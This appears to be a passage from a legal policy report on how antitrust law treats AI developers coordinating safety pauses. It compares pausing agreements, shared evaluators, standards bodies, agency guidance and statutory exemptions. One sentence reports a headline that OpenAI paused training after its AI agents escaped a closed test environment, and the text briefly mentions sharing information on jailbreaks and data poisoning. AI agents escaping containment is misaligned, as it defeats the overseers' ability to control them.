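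### Collective agreements in Europe

EU competition law also has a labor exemption. In *Albany* (1999), a Dutch textile company refused to pay into an industry pension fund set up by employers and unions, arguing that compulsory membership restricted competition. The Court of Justice held that collective agreements to improve working conditions fall outside the ban on anticompetitive agreements because of their nature and purpose. A union contract that stopped broadcasters from replacing their own writers with AI would probably qualify, much as it would under the American labor exemptions.

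The exemption may be narrower when a union tries to keep work away from other workers. In *Holship* (2016), a Norwegian union threatened to boycott a freight company unless it gave registered dockworkers priority in unloading ships, although the company had its own employees for this work. The court of the European Free Trade Association, which interprets similar competition rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, held that the *Albany* exemption did not cover the priority rule or the boycott. It reasoned that both went beyond improving working conditions and protected one group of workers at the expense of another. The U.S. Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite result under labor law in the container cases.

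## Arrangements that avoid a direct promise between competitors

Because American courts are unlikely to accept safety as a defense of a general slowdown, developers have good reason to look for arrangements that do not need that defense. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several ways to work together on safety without a waiver. But the arrangements with the lowest legal risk tend to give a developer the least assurance about what its rivals will do.

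### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett set out their scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarizes it, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
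4. During the pause, developers analyze the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A company acting alone can test its own model, shelve it if it fails, fix the problem and decide when to resume. The antitrust problem arises mainly when one company's failed test stops another company's work.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the other developers stop. With voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. With a pausing agreement, they sign a contract that requires them to have a third party test their models, notify one another of failures, and pause. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside evaluator. With pausing requirements, they are legally required to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust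 risk in voluntary pausing and none in obeying a legal requirement.

### Why the useful parts of a pause are also evidence

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by pausing if its rivals paused too, because it would avoid a costly accident, but would lose $2 billion in sales if it paused alone. It should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rivals will join is at least two in three. A signed commitment makes them more likely to join. With notice, each company knows when to stop, and with verification, it can check that the others have stopped.

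In a lawsuit, the signed commitment would be direct proof of an agreement. The notices would show when each company learned that a competitor's product would be late, and the inspection records would show that each held back its product while watching the others do the same. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire" of a coordinated pause.

A pause without these features is easy to defend but may never happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, although some developers may have disagreed that a pause was necessary.

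### Thresholds that a developer sets for itself

Several developers have published policies describing which test results would make them hold back a model or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Antitrust law leaves companies free to adopt such policies independently. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognized that a manufacturer may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell. Huamani reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs object to companies collectively slowing their progress for safety's sake, which they call a "shortcut," but not to a company doing so on its own. OpenAI slowed its own progress soon after the suit, when it paused training for a second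 time because its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, according to a September headline in Fortune.

A threshold carries the least antitrust risk if it depends only on the developer's own models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is still a unilateral policy, and because it allows OpenAI to be less cautious, it is hard to read as an invitation for rivals to slow down. A pledge to stop as soon as two named competitors stopped would look much more like an offer.

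The OpenAI provision also shows the weakness of this approach, because a developer can relax its own threshold when a rival moves ahead. Outside enforcement can make the commitment somewhat more binding. In 2025 California passed a law that required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, with civil penalties for violations. Such a law makes a developer accountable to the state for its promise without creating any obligation to competitors. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, so a rival can set looser ones.

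### Separate contracts with a common evaluator

Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would give developers more assurance without a contract between them. The auditor would test every frontier model the developers built. Each developer would promise the auditor to pause certain work if its own model failed or if the auditor reported that another developer's had failed.

The promise about a developer's own model is a vertical agreement with a supplier of testing services and poses little danger to competition. The promise about other developers' models has much the same effect as a pausing agreement, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a company that deals with several competitors, the spokes are its agreements with them, and the rim is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Without a rim, the court would judge each spoke as an ordinary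 vertical agreement. The guitar makers' case in the Ninth Circuit failed because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a rim.

In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding that toy manufacturers had formed such a rim. Warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling popular toys at low prices. Toys "R" Us persuaded manufacturers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to withhold those toys from the clubs or sell them only in special packages that made prices hard to compare. The manufacturers wanted the clubs' business and did not want to lose it to one another, but they went along because Toys "R" Us assured them that their competitors were doing the same.

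The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Apple* (2015). Five large publishers disliked Amazon's price of $9.99 for many new e-books. Before opening its e-book store in 2010, Apple signed a separate contract with each of them. The contracts let the publishers set prices up to a cap and let Apple match any lower price elsewhere. Each publisher therefore had a strong reason to take control of prices away from Amazon, but trying to do so alone was risky. Apple kept the publishers informed of how many others had signed. A divided court held that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy and that the per se rule applied.

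An auditor could end up in Apple's position if developers accepted the promise to pause for one another's failures only after hearing that their rivals had accepted it too. They would probably insist on hearing that, because a developer gains little by pausing for a rival that would not pause for it. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could support a colorable argument for the rule of reason. But Apple lost even though it also had a legitimate purpose of its own, opening a bookstore.

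Developers would face similar trouble if they let the auditor decide their release dates. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, state attorneys general want federal guidance to say that the per se rule may apply when competitors use a common pricing algorithm. They cautioned that this could be true even if the competitors adopt the algorithm at different times, though they distinguished an actual agreement from tacit coordination. By analogy, signing with the auditor several months apart would not be enough to protect developers.

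A safer contract would require a developer to pause only when its own model failed an audit, and the developer would sign it regardless of what anyone else did. The auditor could publish its methods and general findings. Rivals could then check their own models for the same problem, but they would have no duty to pause if they found it.

### What METR may tell Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI already share an evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also one of four assessors in the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic describes METR's role as assessing risk and publishing the results, which does not amount to a power to stop work at either company.

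The arrangement could still raise antitrust concerns if commercial secrets reached a competitor through METR. Anthropic treats details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive, and a competitor could use them to estimate when Anthropic's next model would be ready. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

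The redactions reduce antitrust risk because OpenAI can read METR's conclusions without learning Anthropic's plans. But they would also make a pause harder to verify. If OpenAI were deciding whether to hold back a model because of such a report, it would have to rely on the conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them.

METR could safely share its test methods and its findings about models already on sale. It could usually also describe a dangerous behavior and a remedy in general terms. It should leave out commercial plans, as developers should when they exchange information directly. Results for unreleased models are harder to share safely. If METR warned OpenAI that Anthropic's next model could break into corporate networks, OpenAI would also learn that the model was powerful and might be delayed.

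Companies often reduce this problem by combining their data. Until 2023 the federal antitrust agencies recognized a safety zone for certain information exchanges under their 1996 guidance on health care. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asks the agencies to restore the zone and extend it to other aggregated, anonymized or old data. The four developers in *Buist* would have been too few to qualify for the 1996 zone. Three-month-old test results might also come too late to prevent an accident.

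Developers are already unsure what the law allows. ICLE, a law and economics research center, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not know how much they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

OpenAI's program includes a secure on-site workspace, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for assessors. These measures could help keep one company's secrets from reaching another, but restrictions can also weaken the assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

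### Standards bodies

A standards body lets competitors work on a common safety test with customers, insurers and outside experts. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call voluntary standards developed through an open process the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, also prefers this route to a private agreement to restrain innovation. He expects profit-maximizing companies to allow much less innovation than the public needs. He says courts might accept such an agreement if the threat were powerful enough, but he cites no decision in which a court has done so.

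Courts were once much more suspicious of private safety standards. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that the American Gas Association refused to approve its gas burner, although the burner was safer and more efficient than some approved models. The association's members included competing manufacturers, which allegedly influenced the tests, and gas utilities, which refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed and treated the alleged boycott as illegal per se.

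Today courts generally apply the rule of reason to genuine standard-setting. Hovenkamp cites *Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), in which a maker of commercial refrigerators lost its challenge to a private testing program. The Sixth Circuit required a challenger to show that the program had discriminated against it or was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable."

A standards body can still be liable if it lets a competitor misuse its authority. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel, a new company, had developed a safety device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who was also vice chairman of the engineers' committee on boiler standards, helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman sent a reply that implied they were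 unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable because the officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

An AI standards body would therefore need to keep a developer's employees from deciding whether a rival's model passed. It would also need to prevent vote-packing like that in *Allied Tube*, the plastic-pipe case. Both precautions take time, so a standards body is poorly suited to a danger that appears a week before release.

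The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organization's standards work, and it lets the organization limit its liability to actual damages by notifying the federal agencies. To qualify, the organization must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. These protections do not extend to the companies that take part in the organization's work. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, favors safe harbors or presumptions of legality, where appropriate, for coordination on AI standards and safety testing.

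Felstead suggests studying whether a mutual auditor could serve as a standards body. An auditor like METR would probably have to give up sole control of its tests to qualify, because the act requires consensus among a range of interests.

A standard can affect companies that never agreed to it. Hovenkamp notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that do not meet approved standards, and a similar refusal could force an unwilling AI developer to take the test. He also writes that members may agree not to deploy or use a product identified as unsafe. That agreement carries more risk than an insurer's independent decision, because the members would be refusing the product together, as the gas utilities allegedly did. A court would be more likely to accept the agreement if the test were objective and open to every developer. If the "standard" simply prohibited training runs above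 a certain size, a plaintiff could still attack it as an output restriction.

### Use restrictions in customer licenses

A developer can also restrict what its customers do with a model, for example by licensing it to a laboratory on the condition that nobody uses it to make a virus more contagious. This is a vertical agreement, and courts have judged such restrictions under the rule of reason since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), in which a television manufacturer had limited where its retailers could sell. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court had already allowed a patent owner to limit how a licensee could use an invention, under a license that covered amplifiers for home use but not for theaters.

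A customer who challenged the virus clause would usually have to define a market and show that the clause harmed competition in it. That would be difficult if other developers offered similar models on different terms. The developer could also require its customers to pass the restriction on to their own users, so one license could reach thousands of businesses that build products on the model.

The restriction would be harder to defend if it served mainly to exclude competitors. For example, a clause that forbids customers to train a rival model on a model's answers may protect the developer from copying, but it does little to prevent a biological attack. A developer can also limit access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Singh wants regulators to oversee the Glasswing consortium so that it does not become a front for a cartel.

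A license rarely binds rival developers, because they have their own models and do not need it. An exception might be a contract in which Google required developers that rent its computing capacity not to train models above a certain size. The contract would be vertical in form, but Google competes with those developers, so a court might treat it as horizontal.

Even restrictions in separate licenses can become part of a horizontal agreement. A large bank may decide to buy only from AI developers that forbid certain uses. If it persuades each developer to impose the restriction on all customers by promising that the others will do the same, it is doing what Toys "R" Us did with toy manufacturers.

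### Joint petitions to the government

Developers that want every rival to stop can jointly ask for a law. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects such petitions, even if the law would harm competition. In *Noerr*, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws and enforcement that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors. AI developers could therefore jointly draft and lobby for a bill limiting training runs.

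This protection matters in *Buist*. Huamani reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees signed the statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. That request should be protected even though it called for slower progress, so the plaintiffs would need evidence of a separate private agreement.

The antitrust protection for petitioning the government does not cover a boycott meant to put pressure on it. The defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., claimed this protection in their 1990 Supreme Court case because they had refused to take clients in order to win higher fees from the city. The Court rejected the claim because the lawyers had restrained trade to obtain legislation, whereas in *Noerr* any restraint would have resulted from the legislation. AI developers likewise could not lawfully agree to withhold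 their models until Congress passed a safety law.

*Allied Tube* sets another limit. The steel-pipe manufacturer argued that its campaign against plastic pipe was a form of petitioning, because many state and local governments adopt the association's fire code as law. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could not treat the association's vote like a legislature's, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

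### When officials encourage a pause

Without legislation from Congress, informal encouragement from government officials does not protect an agreement among developers to slow down. In *Socony-Vacuum*, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and supported their program to buy surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court answered that even if officials had "winked at" the program or tacitly approved it, the companies had no immunity. The Justice Department also sued the carmakers in the 1969 pollution case, even though the government had encouraged them to work together.

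The same rule applies to the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic says its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company can fulfill that pledge through its own contract, but the accord would not protect an agreement among them to pause whenever one of their models failed.

A legislature can protect the conduct by formally authorizing it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments have this power. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, a state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the private companies that carry it out, so a governor's letter of support would not be enough.

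The fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would go further, with a law that required developers to pause. Felstead notes that complying with a binding legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Such a law could also bind a rival that did not want to pause, although an American law might not reach a developer abroad.

The following table compares these routes with a direct pausing agreement:

| Route | Antitrust risk | Power to bind a rival |
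|---|---|---|
| Developer's own published thresholds | Very low if independent | None |
| Common evaluator, with each developer pausing only for its own failures | Low if the evaluator keeps commercial secrets separate | None, though its findings may persuade rivals |
| Common evaluator, with developers pausing for one another's failures | High | Strong among developers that sign |
| Standards body | Low to moderate, depending on its process and what members agree to refuse | Indirect, through customers, insurers or governments |
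| Use restrictions in licenses | Usually low, but higher if they exclude competitors | None, unless the rival is a customer |
| Joint petition for regulation | Very low for the petition itself | None until a law passes |
| Pause encouraged informally by officials | As high as without the encouragement | Depends on the underlying agreement |
| Direct pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Strong in practice, but a court might not enforce it |
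| Legal requirement to pause | None for compliance | Strong for every developer the law covers |

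## What the FTC and the Justice Department have said and can approve

Informal encouragement from officials does not protect developers from an antitrust suit, but the FTC and the Justice Department can formally tell companies which collaborations they are unlikely to challenge, either by publishing general guidelines or by answering a request about a specific project. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, so a developer that wants guidance on a safety project may have to request it.

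### How the 2000 guidelines worked

The two agencies issued their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* in April 2000. The work behind them included FTC hearings in 1995 on whether rapid technological change called for a different approach to enforcement, according to CEI's *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026), a submission by a free-market research group. The agencies analyzed a collaboration in four steps:

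1. They asked whether the agreement was of a kind that is illegal per se, such as a limit on output. They would still apply the rule of reason if it was ancillary to joint work that could make the companies more efficient.
2. Under the rule of reason, they looked at the nature of the agreement. If harm was evident from its nature or had already happened, they would challenge it without a detailed study of the market, unless its benefits outweighed the harm.
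3. In less obvious cases, they studied the market. They considered the companies' market shares, how long the collaboration would last, and whether each company could still compete independently.
4. If they found likely harm, they weighed it against benefits that the companies could verify and could not practically have achieved with a milder restriction.

At the last step of their analysis, the agencies followed the Supreme Court's decision on engineers' fees. They would therefore have raised the same objection as a court to developers who argued that racing to build AI is too dangerous.

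The guidelines also contained two safety zones, in which the agencies would "presume the arrangements to be lawful without inquiring into particular circumstances," as ICLE quotes them. The general zone covered a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. According to ITIF, a separate zone for competition in research covered a joint research project if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without a detailed market study, or collaborations that amounted to mergers.

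### Why a pact among the leading developers would not have qualified

Suppose two start-ups with 6 and 9 percent of the market for AI coding assistants had opened a joint testing laboratory. Their combined share of 15 percent would have qualified them for the general zone if the laboratory affected no other market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI together would almost certainly have exceeded the zone's 20 percent limit. They could have argued for a very broad market, such as all business software, but chatbot subscribers would not treat most of that software as a substitute.

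Large companies could qualify more easily for the research zone because it was based on the number of competing research efforts instead of sales. If OpenAI and Google had run a joint project on controlling AI agents, they might have qualified by pointing to similar research at Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta. If all four leading developers had joined the project, they would have needed three other organizations with comparable staff, computing capacity and motives. Neither zone covered agreements to limit output, and the agencies would probably have treated a halt in training as one.

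A collaboration outside the zones could still be lawful, since the agencies would apply their ordinary analysis to it. But the largest developers would gain little if the agencies simply restored the old guidelines, because they would again know how the agencies reason but would have no presumption in their favor.

### The withdrawal and the 2026 inquiry

The Justice Department and a divided FTC withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to ITIF, the agencies thought the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms. They were also concerned that the safety zones risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes."

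Two FTC commissioners opposed the withdrawal. Melissa Holyoak warned that it would leave businesses "grasping in the dark." Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, argued that its guidance must properly inform the public of its enforcement position. ICLE, which quotes both statements, also defends the safety zones, pointing out that they never gave immunity or changed the law and only described cases the agencies did not think worth pursuing. That is a fair answer to the agencies' objection, but it also means a customer could always have sued over a collaboration inside a zone.

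On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. They asked which topics, new technologies and business models it should cover, and which legal, economic or technological developments they should consider. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, antitrust specialists on a Chamber panel were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation, which suggests the agencies had not yet provided any.

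### What four research groups asked the agencies to protect

ITIF wants the agencies to restore both safety zones, as well as the older one for exchanges of aggregated data. Its comments on AI concern pricing algorithms, not safety. A group of small developers could benefit from the general zone, but ITIF proposes nothing specific for developers who want to test a dangerous model together.

ICLE would also restore the 20 percent zone, and would add a 25 percent zone for joint research, modeled on a European Union rule. Participants who outgrew either limit would keep their protection for two more years. The leading developers would probably exceed 25 percent as well, so two of ICLE's other proposals would matter more to them, because neither depends on market share. One would protect the exchange of technical information about cyberattacks. The other would protect data sharing if it met four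 conditions:

- An independent third party runs the exchange.
- The data is aggregated or anonymous.
- It excludes current prices, output, capacity and business plans.
- Other companies in the market can take part on equal terms.

These conditions suit a pool of training data better than a warning about one model. If only four developers contributed test results and one model had failed, the other three could probably guess whose it was. They might also infer that its release would be late, and a release date is the kind of business plan that ICLE would exclude.

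CEI addresses AI safety more directly. It asks for a safe harbor that covers both security, meaning protection against attempts to compromise a system, and safety, meaning whether the system behaves as its developer intended. Its examples include models that invent facts or whose behavior drifts. CEI wants to protect information sharing and "industry-led mitigation," a phrase broad enough to include some joint precautions, but it does not argue for joint limits on release.

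Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, makes the broadest proposal for AI in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, a comment he submitted as a scholar at the Mercatus Center. He would let developers agree on common safety tests, "secure deployment practices" and measures to keep models from producing dangerous content. He argues that this cooperation can reduce harm to third parties, a benefit that courts have been reluctant to count. He would withdraw the protection if companies used safety as a pretext for forming a cartel or excluding rivals.

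Abbott's proposal would probably cover a shared filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons, and perhaps a minimum test that every model must pass before release. It would not cover a halt in training. He excludes "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation," and his research safe harbor requires participants to remain free to compete in selling their products. CEI quotes the same exclusions with approval.

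| Comment | AI cooperation it would protect | Joint limits on release |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Small collaborations, joint research and low-risk data exchanges, with no special rule for safety | No specific protection |
| ICLE | Technical threat information, qualifying data pools and research below a market-share limit | No specific protection |
| CEI | Safety and security cooperation, mainly information sharing and mitigation | No specific protection |
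| Abbott | Common tests, standards and technical safeguards | Possibly a minimum test or narrow safeguard, but no general slowdown |

### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The agencies have solved a similar problem before. Some companies hesitated to warn competitors about computer attacks because they feared an antitrust suit. In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that sharing information about hacking methods and defenses "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns," as ICLE quotes it, because such information is very different from information about prices or business plans. The agencies kept this statement in force when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

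In 2000 the Justice Department told an electric power research organization that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The FTC and the Justice Department extended the same reasoning to other industries in their 2014 statement, and Congress added a statutory exemption in 2015.

The statement worked well partly because its subject was narrow. A bank that learns an attacker's internet address can block it without learning anything about another bank's interest rates. Each bank also decides for itself how to respond, so the exchange does not restrict what any of them sells.

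CEI argues that the statement does not adequately cover newer risks. It cites a May 2026 paper by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' nonprofit, which wants members to share information about jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards) and about attempts to corrupt training data. Information about jailbreaks is technical and helps developers defend their products, so the agencies could fairly easily extend the 2014 statement's reasoning to it.

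Test results for an unreleased model would be harder for an agency statement to cover, because they also contain commercial information. The agencies could let companies share information about a danger but not their plans for dealing with it. Google could then tell OpenAI how someone had tricked Google's model into writing malicious software, but not that Google would delay its next version until it had fixed the problem. Such a statement would reduce the legal risk of sharing warnings, but it would not authorize companies to coordinate a pause.

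### How a business review letter works

Companies that cannot wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed course of conduct. The procedure has five steps:

1. The companies write to the department's Antitrust Division and describe what they propose to do. The department does not review conduct that is already under way.
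2. They provide the relevant documents and disclose any side agreements.
3. The department can ask for more information and investigate on its own, for example by interviewing customers and competitors.
4. It answers in writing. It may state its current enforcement intention, decline to give an opinion or take another position.
5. It publishes the request and the answer. It normally publishes the supporting material too, unless the companies show good reason to keep some of it confidential.

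For some joint ventures and information exchanges, the Justice Department has aimed to answer within 60 to 90 days. That period begins only when the department has everything it needs, so the process can take much longer. In March 2020, the two agencies promised to answer within seven days about projects addressing public health and safety in the COVID-19 pandemic. They could make a similar promise for urgent AI dangers. Under the ordinary procedure, a developer that discovered such a danger a few days before a release could hardly count on an answer in time.

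In a favorable letter, the department says only that it does not presently intend to sue. It reserves the right to sue later, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. The letter covers only the companies that joined the request and the conduct they described. If four developers obtained a letter for joint testing and then agreed to delay their models, the letter would not cover the delay.

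New leadership at the Justice Department can also weaken an earlier letter. In a 2015 letter, the department declined to challenge a new patent policy at the IEEE, an engineering organization that sets technical standards. In September 2020, under a different administration, it sent the IEEE a second letter that criticized the policy and urged the organization to reconsider it.

### How an FTC advisory opinion works

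The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. A company files a written request that identifies the parties, describes the proposed conduct, and states the legal question and all the material facts. The full commission may answer if the question is new or substantial and has no clear precedent, or if the answer would be of significant public interest. Otherwise, its staff may answer. The agency publishes the advice, and its rules set no general deadline.

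An opinion from the commission itself gives a company more protection than one from FTC staff, which does not bind the commission. The commission can later revoke its own opinion, but it will not proceed against a company for what the company did in good faith before the revocation. This protection applies only if the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when the FTC tells it to.

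The FTC will not ordinarily advise on a hypothetical plan, or on conduct that it or another government agency is already investigating. The second limit could affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which the FTC was preparing to investigate on September 30, 2026, over potential harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An inquiry into how a chatbot affects its users would not prevent the FTC from advising on a joint testing laboratory. If investigators also examined the companies' safety talks, the FTC could refuse to advise on a plan that resulted from those talks.

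### What the agencies could approve for AI developers

The department's past letters suggest which requests would have the best chance. In July 2020, it reviewed Avanci's plan to license many companies' 5G patents together through one platform and found it "unlikely to harm competition." According to ICLE, one of the main safeguards was that each patent owner could still license its patents separately. A comparable condition for AI would let each developer release its own model whenever it chose, regardless of what a joint laboratory found.

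The same month, the department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about factories that could produce antibody treatments for COVID-19. The companies agreed not to share prices or production costs. Like AI developers, they were responding to a public danger, but they wanted to increase supply, which a coordinated pause would reduce.

Developers could therefore reasonably ask either agency to approve joint tests, a system for reporting accidents or a narrow filter against biological weapons. They could submit a standing plan before an emergency, specifying which test results they would share and with whom, and then use it when a danger appeared.

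An agency could also decide not to challenge a pause, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring. But its decision would not bind a court or stop the other agency or a private plaintiff from suing. Even if the Justice Department had issued a letter clearing the alleged slowdown in *Buist*, the subscribers could still ask for treble damages, and the judge could treat the letter as only the department's opinion.

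State attorneys general could sue too. According to Primack (2026), in *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement*, they have become the country's leading antitrust enforcers, which has displeased the Trump administration's Justice Department. Because the department is already in conflict with the states, a letter from it might do little to discourage them from suing.

Asking for approval also has a drawback for the defendants in *Buist*. A complete request would describe who planned to do what, and the plaintiffs could read it once the department published it. The companies would say that the request covered only a future project. But no letter could retroactively approve the joint safety work that OpenAI has already confirmed.

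### What officials have said since the call for a slowdown

Before the September essays, the administration had encouraged some cooperation among AI companies. In an April 2026 memo that CEI quotes, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government would help companies coordinate against foreign efforts to copy their models. The same month, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, wanted the United States to be "a giant in the AI space globally," but also wanted to keep companies from unlawful information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

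Ferguson gave the first public sign of how the administration viewed Amodei's request for a waiver. On September 15, he told an audience at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He did not name Anthropic, and he said that the view was his own and that President Trump would set federal AI policy.

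Ferguson's concern is strongest where the two requests reinforce each other. If a law required an expensive license to train a large model, and an exemption let the license holders agree on how fast to improve their products, customers could not turn to a new company for something better. The concern applies less to a waiver that only let developers discuss test results. The waiver Amodei requested was narrow, although his essay also proposed coordinated limits on progress.

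Ferguson's remarks also do not rule out new guidelines. He opposed withdrawing the old ones, and wanting companies to know the rules is consistent with refusing to exempt them. Another senior US official was more open to cooperation on September 17, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, Law360 reported.

The administration reacted more harshly to a broad exemption. AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors, so the remark repeats Ferguson's main objection, that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. The headline attributes the remark to the administration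 as a whole, not to a particular official, so it is weaker evidence of what either agency would do than Ferguson's remarks are.

Developers also cannot count on the two agencies to judge independently. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward has taken direct control of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. A president who wanted a safety project to go ahead could probably get favorable answers from both agencies, but the next president could reverse those answers.

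### Why most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance

On November 17, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published answers from a panel of experts on whether competing AI companies should receive special antitrust treatment if they coordinate a slowdown for safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion in the field.

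Several experts thought that the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One suggested that the agencies promptly issue business review letters and advisory opinions to give companies "comfort" and set limits. Another also favored a review letter but doubted that today's agencies would handle the problem well. A third opposed an exemption for a different reason, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe and that the government should regulate them in advance.

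In the published answers, only one author was open to an exemption, and that author considered guidance an acceptable alternative. The author thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, because companies might otherwise gradually stretch what the law allows.

The most detailed argument for guidance was that Congress might write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw its own. Developers have reason to see that flexibility as a drawback, because a joint testing program can take years to build and companies could quickly lose the guidance they had relied on. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in a single day without replacing them.

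## Statutory exemptions for safety cooperation

Unlike agency guidance, an act of Congress can stop a subscriber from suing AI developers, because the judge in a private suit has to apply it. Congress has often exempted cooperation among competitors from antitrust law, usually for one industry or one kind of danger. In July 2026, four members of Congress proposed an exemption that would cover agreements to delay or limit AI, the kind the plaintiffs allege in *Buist*.

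### Research ventures and cyber threats

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to companies that do research together. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. In return, the government publishes the companies' names and the venture's aims.

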